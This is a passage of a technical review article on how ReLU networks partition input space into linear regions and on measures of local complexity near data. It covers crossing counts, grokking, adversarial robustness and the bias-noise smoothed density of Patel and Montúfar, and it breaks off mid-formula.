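# Density of linear regions near data as a measure of neural network training and robustness

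## Linear regions and activation patterns in a ReLU network

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden neurons all apply the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Because the graph of this function consists of two straight pieces, the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a single affine function, meaning a linear map plus a constant, on each. The density of these regions around given inputs, such as the training data, is usually called "local complexity". Much of the interest in it comes from *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024), which reported that the density near data points falls late in training, long after a network has fitted its examples, and that the network gets better at handling new or deliberately altered inputs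 after this fall begins.

### From neurons to affine pieces

The input to a network is a list of numbers x, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant (its bias) to get its pre-activation z. It then applies ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Neurons in the next layer do the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on. The final layer takes weighted sums without applying ReLU. In a classifier, these sums are scores, one per class, and the highest score gives the predicted class. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples.

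For any one input, every hidden neuron is either on (z is positive) or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern. Suppose the pattern stays fixed while the input moves a little. A neuron that is on outputs z itself, and a neuron that is off outputs 0, so the corner in the ReLU function no longer plays any part. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this with one diagonal matrix D per layer, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W and bias vectors b, the network is

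f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Ax + b, where A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃. A and b depend on the input only through the activation pattern.

A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and together the regions partition the input space. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that every such region is convex. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in use, some of which merge neighbouring regions that have the same affine function. For most choices of weights, merging makes little difference to the count, because most patterns have their own affine function.

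### Three neurons in the plane

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons with pre-activations

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Let the output be f = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) − 2·max(0, z₃).

Each neuron switches on or off at the inputs where its pre-activation is zero, and these inputs form its neuron boundary. Here the boundaries are the vertical axis, the horizontal axis, and the slanted line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). These three lines enclose a triangle and divide the plane into seven regions.

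| Neurons 1, 2, 3 | A point in the region | f(x) there |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off | (0.3, 0.3) | x₁ + x₂ |
| on, on, on | (1, 1) | −x₁ − x₂ + 2 |
| on, off, off | (0.5, −1) | x₁ |
| on, off, on | (2, −0.5) | −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 |
| off, on, off | (−1, 0.5) | x₂ |
| off, on, on | (−0.5, 2) | −2x₁ − x₂ + 2 |
| off, off, off | (−1, −1) | 0 |

Three neurons allow eight on/off lists, but "off, off, on" never occurs, since two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1.

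A and b change across the triangle's slanted side. Inside the triangle, neuron 3 is off, so A = (1, 1) and b = 0. Across the slanted side, neuron 3 is on and contributes −2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so A = (−1, −1) and b = 2. Both formulas give 1 on the slanted side, so the function is continuous there, although its slope jumps.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, which is different from a boundary between linear regions. Suppose this network predicts "cat" when f is above ½ and "dog" otherwise. Inside the triangle, the class changes along the line x₁ + x₂ = ½, which runs through the middle of the region, so an input can change class without leaving its region. Along the slanted side of the triangle, f equals 1 and the prediction is "cat" on both sides, so an input can cross into another region and keep its class.

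The same curve shows what happens in deeper layers. If we add a second hidden layer with one neuron whose pre-activation is the old output f minus ½, that neuron's boundary is where f = ½. In the triangle, this is the segment x₁ + x₂ = ½, which meets the boundary of neuron 2 at (½, 0). Below neuron 2's boundary, neuron 2 is off, so x₂ drops out of the formula and the new boundary continues as the vertical line x₁ = ½. It bends at (0, ½) for the same reason. Another piece of the new boundary runs along x₁ + x₂ = 1½ and bends where it meets the two axes. The new neuron cuts six of the seven regions in two, bringing the total to 13. It doesn't cut the region where all three earlier neurons are off, because its pre-activation there is always −½.

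Hanin and Rolnick proved the general rule that, inside any region formed by the earlier layers, a deeper neuron's boundary lies on a single hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example similar to the one above. A second-layer neuron again cuts six of seven regions, but its bent boundary closes into a ring.

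### Why the total number of regions says little

A function with more pieces can take more complicated shapes, so theorists long used the total number of regions to measure what a network can express. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns. For a single hidden layer of n neurons on d inputs, the exact maximum is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, as above.

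Depth greatly raises the maximum number of linear regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed this with a folding construction in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. If 16 neurons receive the same input coordinate, their weights can be set so that the alternating sum of their outputs zigzags between 0 and 1, which maps 16 successive intervals of that coordinate onto one interval. With 16 such neurons for each coordinate, a two-input network maps 16 × 16 = 256 squares of the input plane onto a single square. Each line that the next layer draws on that square then appears 256 times in the input plane. For three hidden layers of 32 neurons, where the first two fold and the third draws the lines, their formula gives at least 34,668,544 regions, while a single layer with the same 96 neurons can have at most 4,657.

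These hand-set weights are fragile, though. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added slight random noise to the weights and biases of a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons, and most of the linear pieces vanished. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) say that random starting weights are highly unlikely to give exponentially many regions. They had to restrict the weights in a special way to get that many and keep them during training.

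Hanin and Rolnick's paper on activation patterns bounds the expected number of regions per unit volume of input space by (T·N)^d / d!, where N is the number of neurons, d is the input dimension (no larger than N) and T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Because d! grows roughly like (d/e)^d, the bound is about (constant × N / d)^d. Depth does not appear in the bound. The intuition is easiest to see along a line through input space, where a neuron adds a breakpoint each time its pre-activation crosses zero. Many crossings require either large swings in the pre-activation or a finely tuned bias, and random weights are unlikely to produce either. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints, whichever layer it is in. For the whole input space, the corresponding estimate is N^d / d!, which gives 4,608 for the network with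 three layers of 32, close to the figure for a shallow network and far below 34 million.

The theorem applies to trained networks only if T stays bounded, a condition Hanin and Rolnick tested experimentally but did not prove. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and counted regions on planes through the input space. The count began near the estimate, dipped slightly and recovered. Randomizing the labels, which forces a network to memorize, raised counts only by a small factor.

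Gaines and Bi trained small networks on synthetic clustering problems and counted every region exactly, which allows a sharper check. For their networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, the table compares the average counts with the estimate N⁴/24 and with the number of regions that Montúfar and colleagues' construction shows is possible.

| Hidden layers | Counted after training | Estimate N⁴/24 | Possible with hand-set weights (at least) |
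|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 43,691 | 644,352 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 221,184 | 165 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 699,051 | 42 billion |

The trained networks' region counts are within about 11 per cent of the estimate. With five inputs, the counts are further from the estimate (the deepest networks had 5.03 million regions against an estimated 8.95 million) but still far below the maximum. In these cases, the total depends mostly on the numbers of neurons and inputs, which are known before training.

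When the total does change a lot, it is hard to interpret. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained the same three-layer, 96-neuron architecture on random points in a square with random labels, and counted the regions inside the square exactly. Every run started with about 1,151 regions. By the end of training the count was 2,436 with 200 points, 4,229 with 500, and only 41 with 10,000. The network trained on 10,000 points also failed to form a useful decision boundary, so a low total may belong to a network that has failed to learn. As the number of points grows from 200 to 10,000, the total first rises and then collapses, although the task only gets harder.

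Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient general method exists under standard assumptions. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count to within an exponential factor is intractable.

### Looking near the data

Most regions are also nowhere near any data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the input space has 784 dimensions, and N^d / d! is enormous for a network of ordinary width. The 60,000 images in the full training set can occupy at most 60,000 regions, and they may occupy far fewer. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments on networks with one hidden layer in which the data occupy fewer patterns after training than one would expect from the number of neurons.

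The regions that contain data are also unrepresentative of the rest. Gaines and Bi proved that the average region has at most 2d neighbours, where d is the input dimension, whatever the network's width and depth. In networks trained on house prices, digits and small photographs, the regions that contained training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours. For the two image sets, they examined later layers, with 5 and 10 dimensions, instead of the raw pixels. They have no full explanation for the difference, but an average over the whole space would not show it.

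Nearby boundaries also affect how stable a prediction is. The distance from an input to the nearest neuron boundary is the smallest value, over all neurons, of |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. In their paper on the complexity of linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance on MNIST networks and found that it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. They suggested it as a rough lower limit on how far an input must move before its class changes, since two points in one region are unlikely to get different labels. Two such points can still get different labels in the three-neuron example, where the decision boundary runs through the middle of the triangle, so a large region around a point does not by itself guarantee a stable prediction.

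Researchers have since built local measures, which count or average neuron boundaries around chosen points, and tools that draw the partition exactly on a two-dimensional slice. The claims about these measures concern two kinds of improvement that appear late in training.

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half improved very little until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

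An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard way to find one is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. It repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each input value, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if the total change exceeds the limit. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack.

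PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. For example, if the network is extremely confident, the gradient may round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. It combines two improved versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than in the original paper.

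Humayun and colleagues' measure of region density can be computed from the network and a set of input points, without labels or a loss function. In principle, it could show a change while the loss and accuracy curves are flat, as they can be for most of a grokking run. The main question about these measures is whether region density near the data reveals something about a network that its loss and accuracy do not.

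## Counting the neurons that switch near a data point

Humayun and colleagues estimate local complexity by placing a few dozen points around an input and counting the neurons that are on at some of these points and off at others. The method first appeared in *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023), an earlier version of their 2024 paper. For an input x, it has four steps:

1. Draw P random directions v, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another.
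2. Starting from x, go a distance r forwards and backwards along each direction. This gives 2P points, x + r·v and x − r·v for each v.
3. Pass the 2P points through the network and record every hidden neuron's pre-activation at each of them.
4. In each layer, count the neurons whose pre-activation does not have the same sign at all 2P points, and add up these numbers over the layers.

The 2P points are the corners of a cross-polytope, which is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. If a neuron is on at one corner and off at another, its boundary must pass between them. The crossing count is the total number of these neurons. The published code, *local complexity*, also returns the share of a layer's neurons that switch.

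Humayun and colleagues usually set P = 25 and r = 0.005, so each input needs 50 points. For ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, they reduced r to 0.0001 for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They average the count over about 1,000 training images and at least as many test images and random points. The method needs only forward passes. It took about 28 seconds to process 1,000 images on an RTX 8000 graphics card, using a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet.

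As a small example, let x = (1, 1) and r = 0.1, and let the two directions lie along the axes. The table gives the pre-activations of three neurons at the four points.

| Pre-activation | (1.1, 1) | (0.9, 1) | (1, 1.1) | (1, 0.9) | Signs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2.15 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 | no |
| x₂ − 3 | −2 | −2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | no |

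The count is 1. A square window that extends 0.1 to each side of x would give a count of 2, because the second pre-activation is +0.05 at the corner (1.1, 1.1).

The orientation of the diamond can also affect the count. If the second pre-activation were x₁ + x₂ − 2.12, the points in the table would still all lie on one side of its boundary, but directions along the diagonals would put one point at roughly (1.07, 1.07), on the other side. Averaging over a thousand inputs, each with its own random directions, evens out this effect.

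### How far the points reach

For a neuron in the first layer with weights w, the pre-activation at x ± r·v is z(x) ± r(w·v). If r|w·v| is smaller than |z(x)| for every direction, all the points have the same sign as x. If it is larger for even one direction, the two points along that direction have opposite signs. The neuron therefore adds to the count exactly when

r · max|w·v| > |z(x)|,

where the maximum runs over the P directions. In the example, the first neuron meets this condition (0.1 > 0.05) and the second does not (0.1 < 0.15). Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number changes both sides equally, so larger weights do not by themselves raise the count.

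Dividing both sides by the length of w turns the right-hand side into the distance from x to the neuron's boundary, and the left-hand side into r times the largest absolute cosine between w and any of the directions. In the plane, one of two perpendicular directions always has an absolute cosine of at least about 0.71 with w, so the points reach most of the way to a boundary at distance r.

Random directions reach much less far towards a neuron's boundary in high dimensions. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A random direction in a space of that size is almost at right angles to any given w. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, and the largest of 25 such cosines is usually a little over twice that. So 25 directions reach only about 2r/√3072, or 0.04r,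 towards the boundary, which is 0.0002 when r = 0.005.

This calculation follows from the definition and does not appear in Humayun and colleagues' paper, but it affects how one should read their results. If a boundary moves from 0.0001 to 0.0003 away from an image, it will usually drop out of the count, although it is still far closer to the image than r. A falling count could therefore reflect movements much smaller than the changes that adversarial attacks make.

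Adding directions hardly helps. By the same reasoning, 200 directions reach only about a third further than 25, and a full set of 3,072 would reach about 0.07r. This fits an experiment by Humayun and colleagues, in which the count levelled off as they increased P on a random network. They concluded that a few directions are enough. That is reasonable for following a trend, but the count can level off even when it misses some boundaries within distance r.

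The choice of r matters much more than the number of directions, because the reach is proportional to r. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) uses 12 directions, with r = 0.001 for ResNet18 and r = 0.005 for its other networks. Using 12 directions instead of 25 shortens the reach by only about an eighth, while a fivefold cut in r shortens it fivefold.

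Like r, the scale of the inputs affects the count. A radius of 0.005 is 255 times smaller relative to the image when pixel values run from 0 to 255 than when they run from 0 to 1. Two networks that compute the same function of the picture, one on each scale, would therefore get different counts.

Rounding errors may also be a problem when r is very small. In a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, a common input size for ResNet18, a step of length 0.0001 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0000003. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding errors are a noticeable fraction of the step and could determine some of the signs.

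### What the count misses in deeper layers

If no earlier neuron switches inside the diamond, a deeper neuron's pre-activation z is an affine function of the input there, and the condition above still holds with the gradient of z in place of w. If an earlier neuron does switch, the deeper neuron's boundary can bend inside the diamond, and checking only the corners may miss it.

This can happen even with a single input. Suppose two first-layer neurons have pre-activations x − 1 and 1 − x, and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation

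z = 0.05 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x),

which equals 0.05 minus the distance from x to 1. Around x = 1 with r = 0.1, the two points are 0.9 and 1.1. Both first-layer neurons change sign between them. The second-layer neuron has z = −0.05 at both points, so it does not add to the count. Yet it is on at x = 1 itself and switches twice in between, at 0.95 and 1.05. The count is 2, although three neurons switch.

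The crossing count is a lower bound on the number of neurons that switch in the neighbourhood. A pre-activation changes continuously with the input, so if it is positive at one corner of the diamond and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere on the straight line between them. That line lies inside the diamond, so every neuron counted switches in the neighbourhood.

Humayun and colleagues also worried that each layer stretches and distorts the set of points. To measure this, they joined every corner to every other corner except the one opposite it, and calculated the eccentricity, which is the greatest distance from a corner to any other along these connections. They did this for 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images at each layer of a convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters all over an image. The distortion stayed low when the radius r was 0.014 or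 less, but grew almost exponentially with depth at larger radii.

In a ResNet18, the layers shrank the neighbourhood instead, and small radii were again more stable. These results support the usual choice of r = 0.005 for the two networks tested, but a transformer would need its own test. The test also does not show how many switching neurons the count misses, because boundaries can bend inside a neighbourhood that keeps its size.

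### Crossings and regions

The crossing count also doesn't determine the number of regions. If ten neuron boundaries cross a neighbourhood without meeting inside it, they divide it into 11 regions. If they all cut across one another and the neighbourhood has at least ten dimensions, there can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. When the crossing count falls from 10 to 5, the number of regions may fall from 11 to 6 or from 1,024 to 32.

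The same three researchers use the name "local complexity" for both quantities. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), they define it as the number of regions in a neighbourhood and derive an upper bound from the number of crossing neurons. The bound assumes the neighbourhood is too small for any boundary to bend inside it. It also requires counting every crossing neuron, and the 2P points may miss some.

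Humayun and colleagues compared the crossing count with exact region counts from SplineCam, a tool that computes the partition on a two-dimensional slice. They trained a fully connected network of depth 3 and width 200 on MNIST for 100,000 steps. At 20 checkpoints, they applied both methods using a radius of 0.001 around each of 500 training images. Both counts fell, rose and fell again during training.

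This is good evidence that the crossing count can follow the general trend in this network. It is weaker evidence about individual images, because Humayun and colleagues report only the two average curves, not how closely the methods agree on each image. The methods also covered different neighbourhoods, since SplineCam used a flat slice and the crossing count used a 25-dimensional shape. The approximation should work best when the network is shallow and the radius is small, as they were here.

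They also made the comparison on a network with only two inputs, where they could draw the whole partition. They computed the crossing count at each point of a 300 × 300 grid. High counts traced the neuron boundaries when the radius was small, but the picture blurred at larger radii.

In a third test, Humayun and colleagues used what they describe as a linear network, with 50 layers of 400 neurons each and no biases. All the hyperplanes in such a network pass through the origin, and the method found every one of them there, for radii from 0.0001 to 10 and with as few as two directions. However, opposite points in a linear network without biases always have opposite pre-activations, so the method could not have failed at any radius.

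The conclusion can still depend on the radius r. In the MNIST experiments, the training curves usually had similar shapes at different radii, but in the shallowest network the fall late in training appeared only at the larger radii.

Comparing different networks is even riskier. With the same radius and number of directions, Fahradyan and colleagues found average counts of about 48 for a small vision transformer, 12 for a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and 2,483 for Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. These networks differ in their number of neurons and kind of input, so the counts do not show which has the simplest function near its data.

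### Earlier counts along paths and in balls

The crossing count developed from earlier measures taken as an input moves along a path. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, moved the input along a curve, such as a circular arc between two MNIST images, and counted how often neurons switched. In networks with random weights and activation functions that level off at both ends, the number of switches grew exponentially with depth but not with width.

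They traced this growth to the length of the curve. Each layer stretches and bends the curve, so it crosses more boundaries in the next layer. How fast this happens depends on the scale of the initial weights. This is consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's depth-free bound on the number of regions, because the constant in that bound depends on the gradients, which can grow from layer to layer when the initial weights are large.

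Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, took the idea to trained networks. They shifted an image sideways by 28 different amounts, joined the shifted copies into a closed path, and placed k evenly spaced points z₀, …, z₍ₖ₋₁₎ on it. If c(z) is the activation pattern at z, written as a list of zeros and ones, their measure is

t = Σ ‖c(zᵢ) − c(zᵢ₊₁)‖₁,

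which is the number of neurons that differ between neighbouring points, added up around the path. A neuron can contribute many times, whereas it can add only 1 to the crossing count. The path also stays close to realistic images, while the random directions in Humayun and colleagues' method amount to adding faint noise. Both methods can miss a neuron that switches on and off again between two points.

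Novak and colleagues tested whether the measure could predict generalization. They trained 2,160 networks of many sizes until each fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. The number of switches did not generally track the gap between training and test accuracy, largely because bigger networks have more neurons to switch. The gap did track the size of the gradient of the class probabilities with respect to the input.

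The number of switches was a better guide to the generalization gap in pairs of networks that differed in one setting. It correlated with the gap when the change was replacing true labels with random ones, adding shifted copies of the training images, or using a different activation function. The only exception was the comparison between training on small batches and training on the whole dataset at once. Such counts are thus more useful for comparing networks with the same architecture than for ranking networks with different architectures.

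Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, instead calculated an upper bound on the number of linear regions in a ball of radius r around x. For each neuron, they computed a limit on how much its pre-activation z could change within the ball. If |z(x)| is larger than this limit, the neuron cannot switch inside the ball. If this test fails to rule out C neurons, the ball contains at most 2^C regions, and when C = 0 it contains exactly one.

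The limits for one layer depend on those for the layer before. Zhu and colleagues add up the worst cases for the earlier neurons, even if these cannot all occur together, so the bound can become loose in deep networks. It also takes a lot of computation. Their experiments used 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 4, shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, and networks with two or three hidden layers. With r = 0.4, the bound around the data fell for the first several passes through the training set and then rose.

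The diamond of radius r lies inside the ball of radius r, so the number of neurons that switch in the ball is at least the crossing count and at most C. Computing both bounds on the same small network would show how many switching neurons the crossing count could miss.

### Do all regions matter equally?

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that neighbouring regions can have almost the same affine function. A network may therefore have many regions in an area where its output is nearly linear.

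The crossing count does not depend on the weights of the final layer, although they help determine how sharply the output bends. In the three-neuron network from the previous section, the gradient flips from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) at the slanted side of the triangle because the third neuron has an output weight of −2. With a weight of −0.002, the gradient would change only to (0.998, 0.998), but the crossing count would be the same.

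Gamba and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called absolute deviation. It is the integral of |f − a| along a line between two inputs, where f is the network's output and a is the straight line joining the values of f at the two ends. The deviation is small if the affine functions in the regions along the line are all similar, however many regions there are.

They measured both quantities along 1,024 closed paths, each joining a CIFAR training image to shifted copies of itself. They used ResNet18 and VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network. To find the regions, they calculated where the next neuron boundary lay and moved the input there. This avoids skipping narrow regions, which can happen with evenly spaced points. The rank correlation between the number of regions and the deviation was only between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 would mean that the paths ranked in the same order on both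 measures.

They also gave some of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. A network has to learn a more irregular function to fit those labels. The table shows the percentage of paths on which each measure was higher in a network trained with some wrong labels than in one trained on clean labels.

| Noisy labels | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, regions | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
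| 20% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 78 |
| 60% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 86 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | 99 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With noisy labels, the deviation rose on almost every path in both architectures. The number of regions mostly rose in ResNet18 but fell on almost every path in VGG8. Someone who knew only the number of regions in VGG8 would conclude that it had learned a simpler function from the noisy labels.

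Varying the width gave a similar result. In ResNet18s trained with 20% noisy labels, the number of regions kept rising as the networks became wider. The deviation and the test error both peaked at the width where the network could just fit all the training labels, then fell at larger widths.

These results come mainly from comparing separately trained networks, and the paths cover shifts of several pixels, far larger than the neighbourhoods used in the crossing count. They therefore do not rule out using the count to follow one network during training. When Gamba and colleagues compared trained networks with the same networks at their starting weights, the two measures usually rose together, although in some ResNet18s the number of regions did not rise on about a fifth of the paths.

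The objection does apply to inferences from the count. When the crossing count falls, fewer neurons switch among the chosen points. To conclude that the function has become straighter there, one also needs to measure how much its slope changes.

Another weakness is that the count depends on a fixed radius and a random set of directions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines a smoothed density that avoids both by adding noise to the biases.

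### Networks without exact regions

Many networks, including most current language models, use smooth activation functions and so have no linear regions. Researchers still apply the crossing count to them by recording where pre-activations change sign, but what a sign change means depends on the activation function.

GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below z. It is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The formulas in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) show that it bends most sharply at z = 0, where its second derivative is about 0.8. The bend is wide, with the slope rising from −0.13 at z = −1.41 to 1.13 at z = 1.41, and z changes sign in the middle of it.

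As a result, the crossing count can include small changes in slope and miss large ones. When z goes from −0.01 to 0.01, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, but GELU's rises only from 0.492 to 0.508. Both add 1 to the count. When z goes from 0.2 to 1.2, GELU's slope rises from 0.66 to 1.12, but the count stays the same because z doesn't cross 0.

Larger weights can also make the function bend more sharply without changing the crossing count. If we multiply a GELU neuron's weights and bias by 100, its pre-activation still changes sign at the same inputs, but it passes through the bend 100 times faster, so the neuron behaves much more like a ReLU neuron.

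Humayun and colleagues found similar training curves for GELU and ReLU networks, so the count seems informative for both. For GELU, the count is best read as the number of neurons whose bend is centred near the input.

The interpretation holds even less well for tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Tanh is straightest at zero and bends on either side, so a change of sign marks the middle of its most nearly linear part. Novak and colleagues nevertheless treated zero as the boundary between two regions and found that the resulting count behaved much like the count for piecewise-linear functions.

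Fahradyan and colleagues defend the use of linear regions for smooth networks by pointing out that piecewise affine functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. This does not justify counting sign changes in particular, because a close approximation to GELU needs many breakpoints spread across the bend, and none of them has to be at zero. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) mentions an alternative, the linear mapping number, which extends linear regions to networks with any activation function.

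Gated units complicate matters again. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for SwiGLU, which the language model Llama 3.2 uses:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊗ (Zx),

where W and Z are weight matrices and ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Swish, also known as SiLU, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. Each entry of Wx acts as a gate on the matching entry of Zx. When the gate's pre-activation is very negative, almost nothing gets through.

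The gate opens over a range of inputs. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (2026) divides its behaviour into three ranges, with limits at about −1.28 and 1.28, and notes that for ReLU the middle range shrinks to zero. A change of sign in Wx therefore means that the gate has passed the centre of the middle range. The effect on the output depends on the matching entry of Zx, and is almost nothing if that entry is close to zero. A change of sign in Zx reverses the sign of the unit's output without any bend, so a crossing count for these units should use only Wx.

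Replacing Swish with ReLU would give the gate a sharp switch but would not restore the linear regions, because an open unit would still output the product of two linear functions of x, which is quadratic. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words or image patches, also multiplies quantities that depend on the input. For their GPT model, a small language model of the same general type as ChatGPT, Humayun and colleagues placed the points around the lists of numbers that represent the text and counted switching neurons only in the fully connected layers. Attention still affects the inputs to those layers, but the count does not include any bending within attention itself.

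## Defining region density by adding noise to the biases

Niket Patel and Guido Montúfar introduced the smoothed density in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). With the input fixed, they add small random numbers to the network's biases, which shifts the neuron boundaries slightly. The smoothed density at an input is the average amount of boundary per unit of volume there, taken over these shifts.

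### Why a density needs noise

To measure the density around an input x, we could draw a ball of radius ε around it, add up the area of the neuron boundaries inside, and divide by the ball's volume. In the plane, the "area" of a boundary is its length, and on a line it is the number of breakpoints. To get the density at x itself, we would shrink the ball.

This fails for a fixed network, because the density would be zero almost everywhere and infinite on the boundaries. If x is not on a boundary, a small enough ball around x contains no boundary, so the ratio is 0. If x is on a boundary, the ratio grows without limit as the ball shrinks. In the plane, for example, a straight boundary through x has length 2ε inside a disc of radius ε and area πε², so the ratio is 2/(πε).

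Patel and Montúfar therefore add independent Gaussian noise to every bias, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each boundary now has a range of possible positions, and the expected area inside a small ball shrinks in proportion to the ball's volume. The density at x is

f(x) = lim (ε → 0) E[area of B inside the ball] / volume of the ball,

where B is the set of inputs at which the slope of the noisy network jumps, and E is the average over the noise. The local complexity of the network is the average of f(x) over the data distribution.

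They add noise only to the biases because this moves a boundary without turning it, while noise in the weights both moves and turns it. Adding noise to the weights as well produced a map of the density that looked similar. They also argue that an average over slightly different networks can be more meaningful than a count at one exact setting of the weights. The sawtooth network from the first section lost most of its linear pieces under slight noise, which shows how much a count can depend on the exact weights.

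On a line, f(x) is the expected number of breakpoints per unit length. In higher dimensions, it is easiest to interpret in terms of distance to a boundary. Hanin and Rolnick point out that the inputs within a small distance ε of a boundary form a layer whose volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area. If the density is 5 throughout some part of the input space, at most about 10% of the inputs there are within 0.01 of a boundary.

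Like the crossing count, the density does not determine the number of regions. Özkan and Hirsch (2026) note in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* that boundary area and region counts are directly linked only when the network has a single input.

### One neuron

Patel and Montúfar first work out the density for a network with one input and one hidden neuron, whose output is v·max(0, wx − b). They subtract the bias instead of adding it, so the neuron switches at x = b/w.

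This breakpoint lies between x − ε and x + ε when b lies between w(x − ε) and w(x + ε), an interval of width 2ε|w|. Let ρ be the probability density of the noisy bias. For small ε, the probability that b falls in the interval is about 2ε|w|·ρ(wx). Dividing by 2ε, the length of the interval around x, gives

f(x) = |w|·ρ(wx).

Suppose w = 2, the trained bias is 1 and σ = 0.5. Without noise, the breakpoint is at x = 0.5. There, wx is 1, the centre of the bias distribution, so ρ is about 0.80 and the density is about 1.60. At x = 1, wx is two standard deviations above the trained bias, so ρ is about 0.11 and the density is about 0.22.

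A density of 1.60 means that the noisy breakpoint has about a 3.2% probability (2 × 0.01 × 1.60) of landing within 0.01 of x = 0.5. The breakpoint's position has a standard deviation of σ/|w| = 0.25, so halving σ keeps it closer to 0.5 and changes the densities to 3.19 at x = 0.5 and 0.001 at x = 1. The choice of σ can change the density at a point by a factor of 200.

### The formula for a whole network

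For neuron i, let sᵢ(x) be the weighted sum of its inputs before the bias bᵢ is subtracted, so that its pre-activation is sᵢ(x) − bᵢ. Theorem 2 in Patel and Montúfar's paper gives

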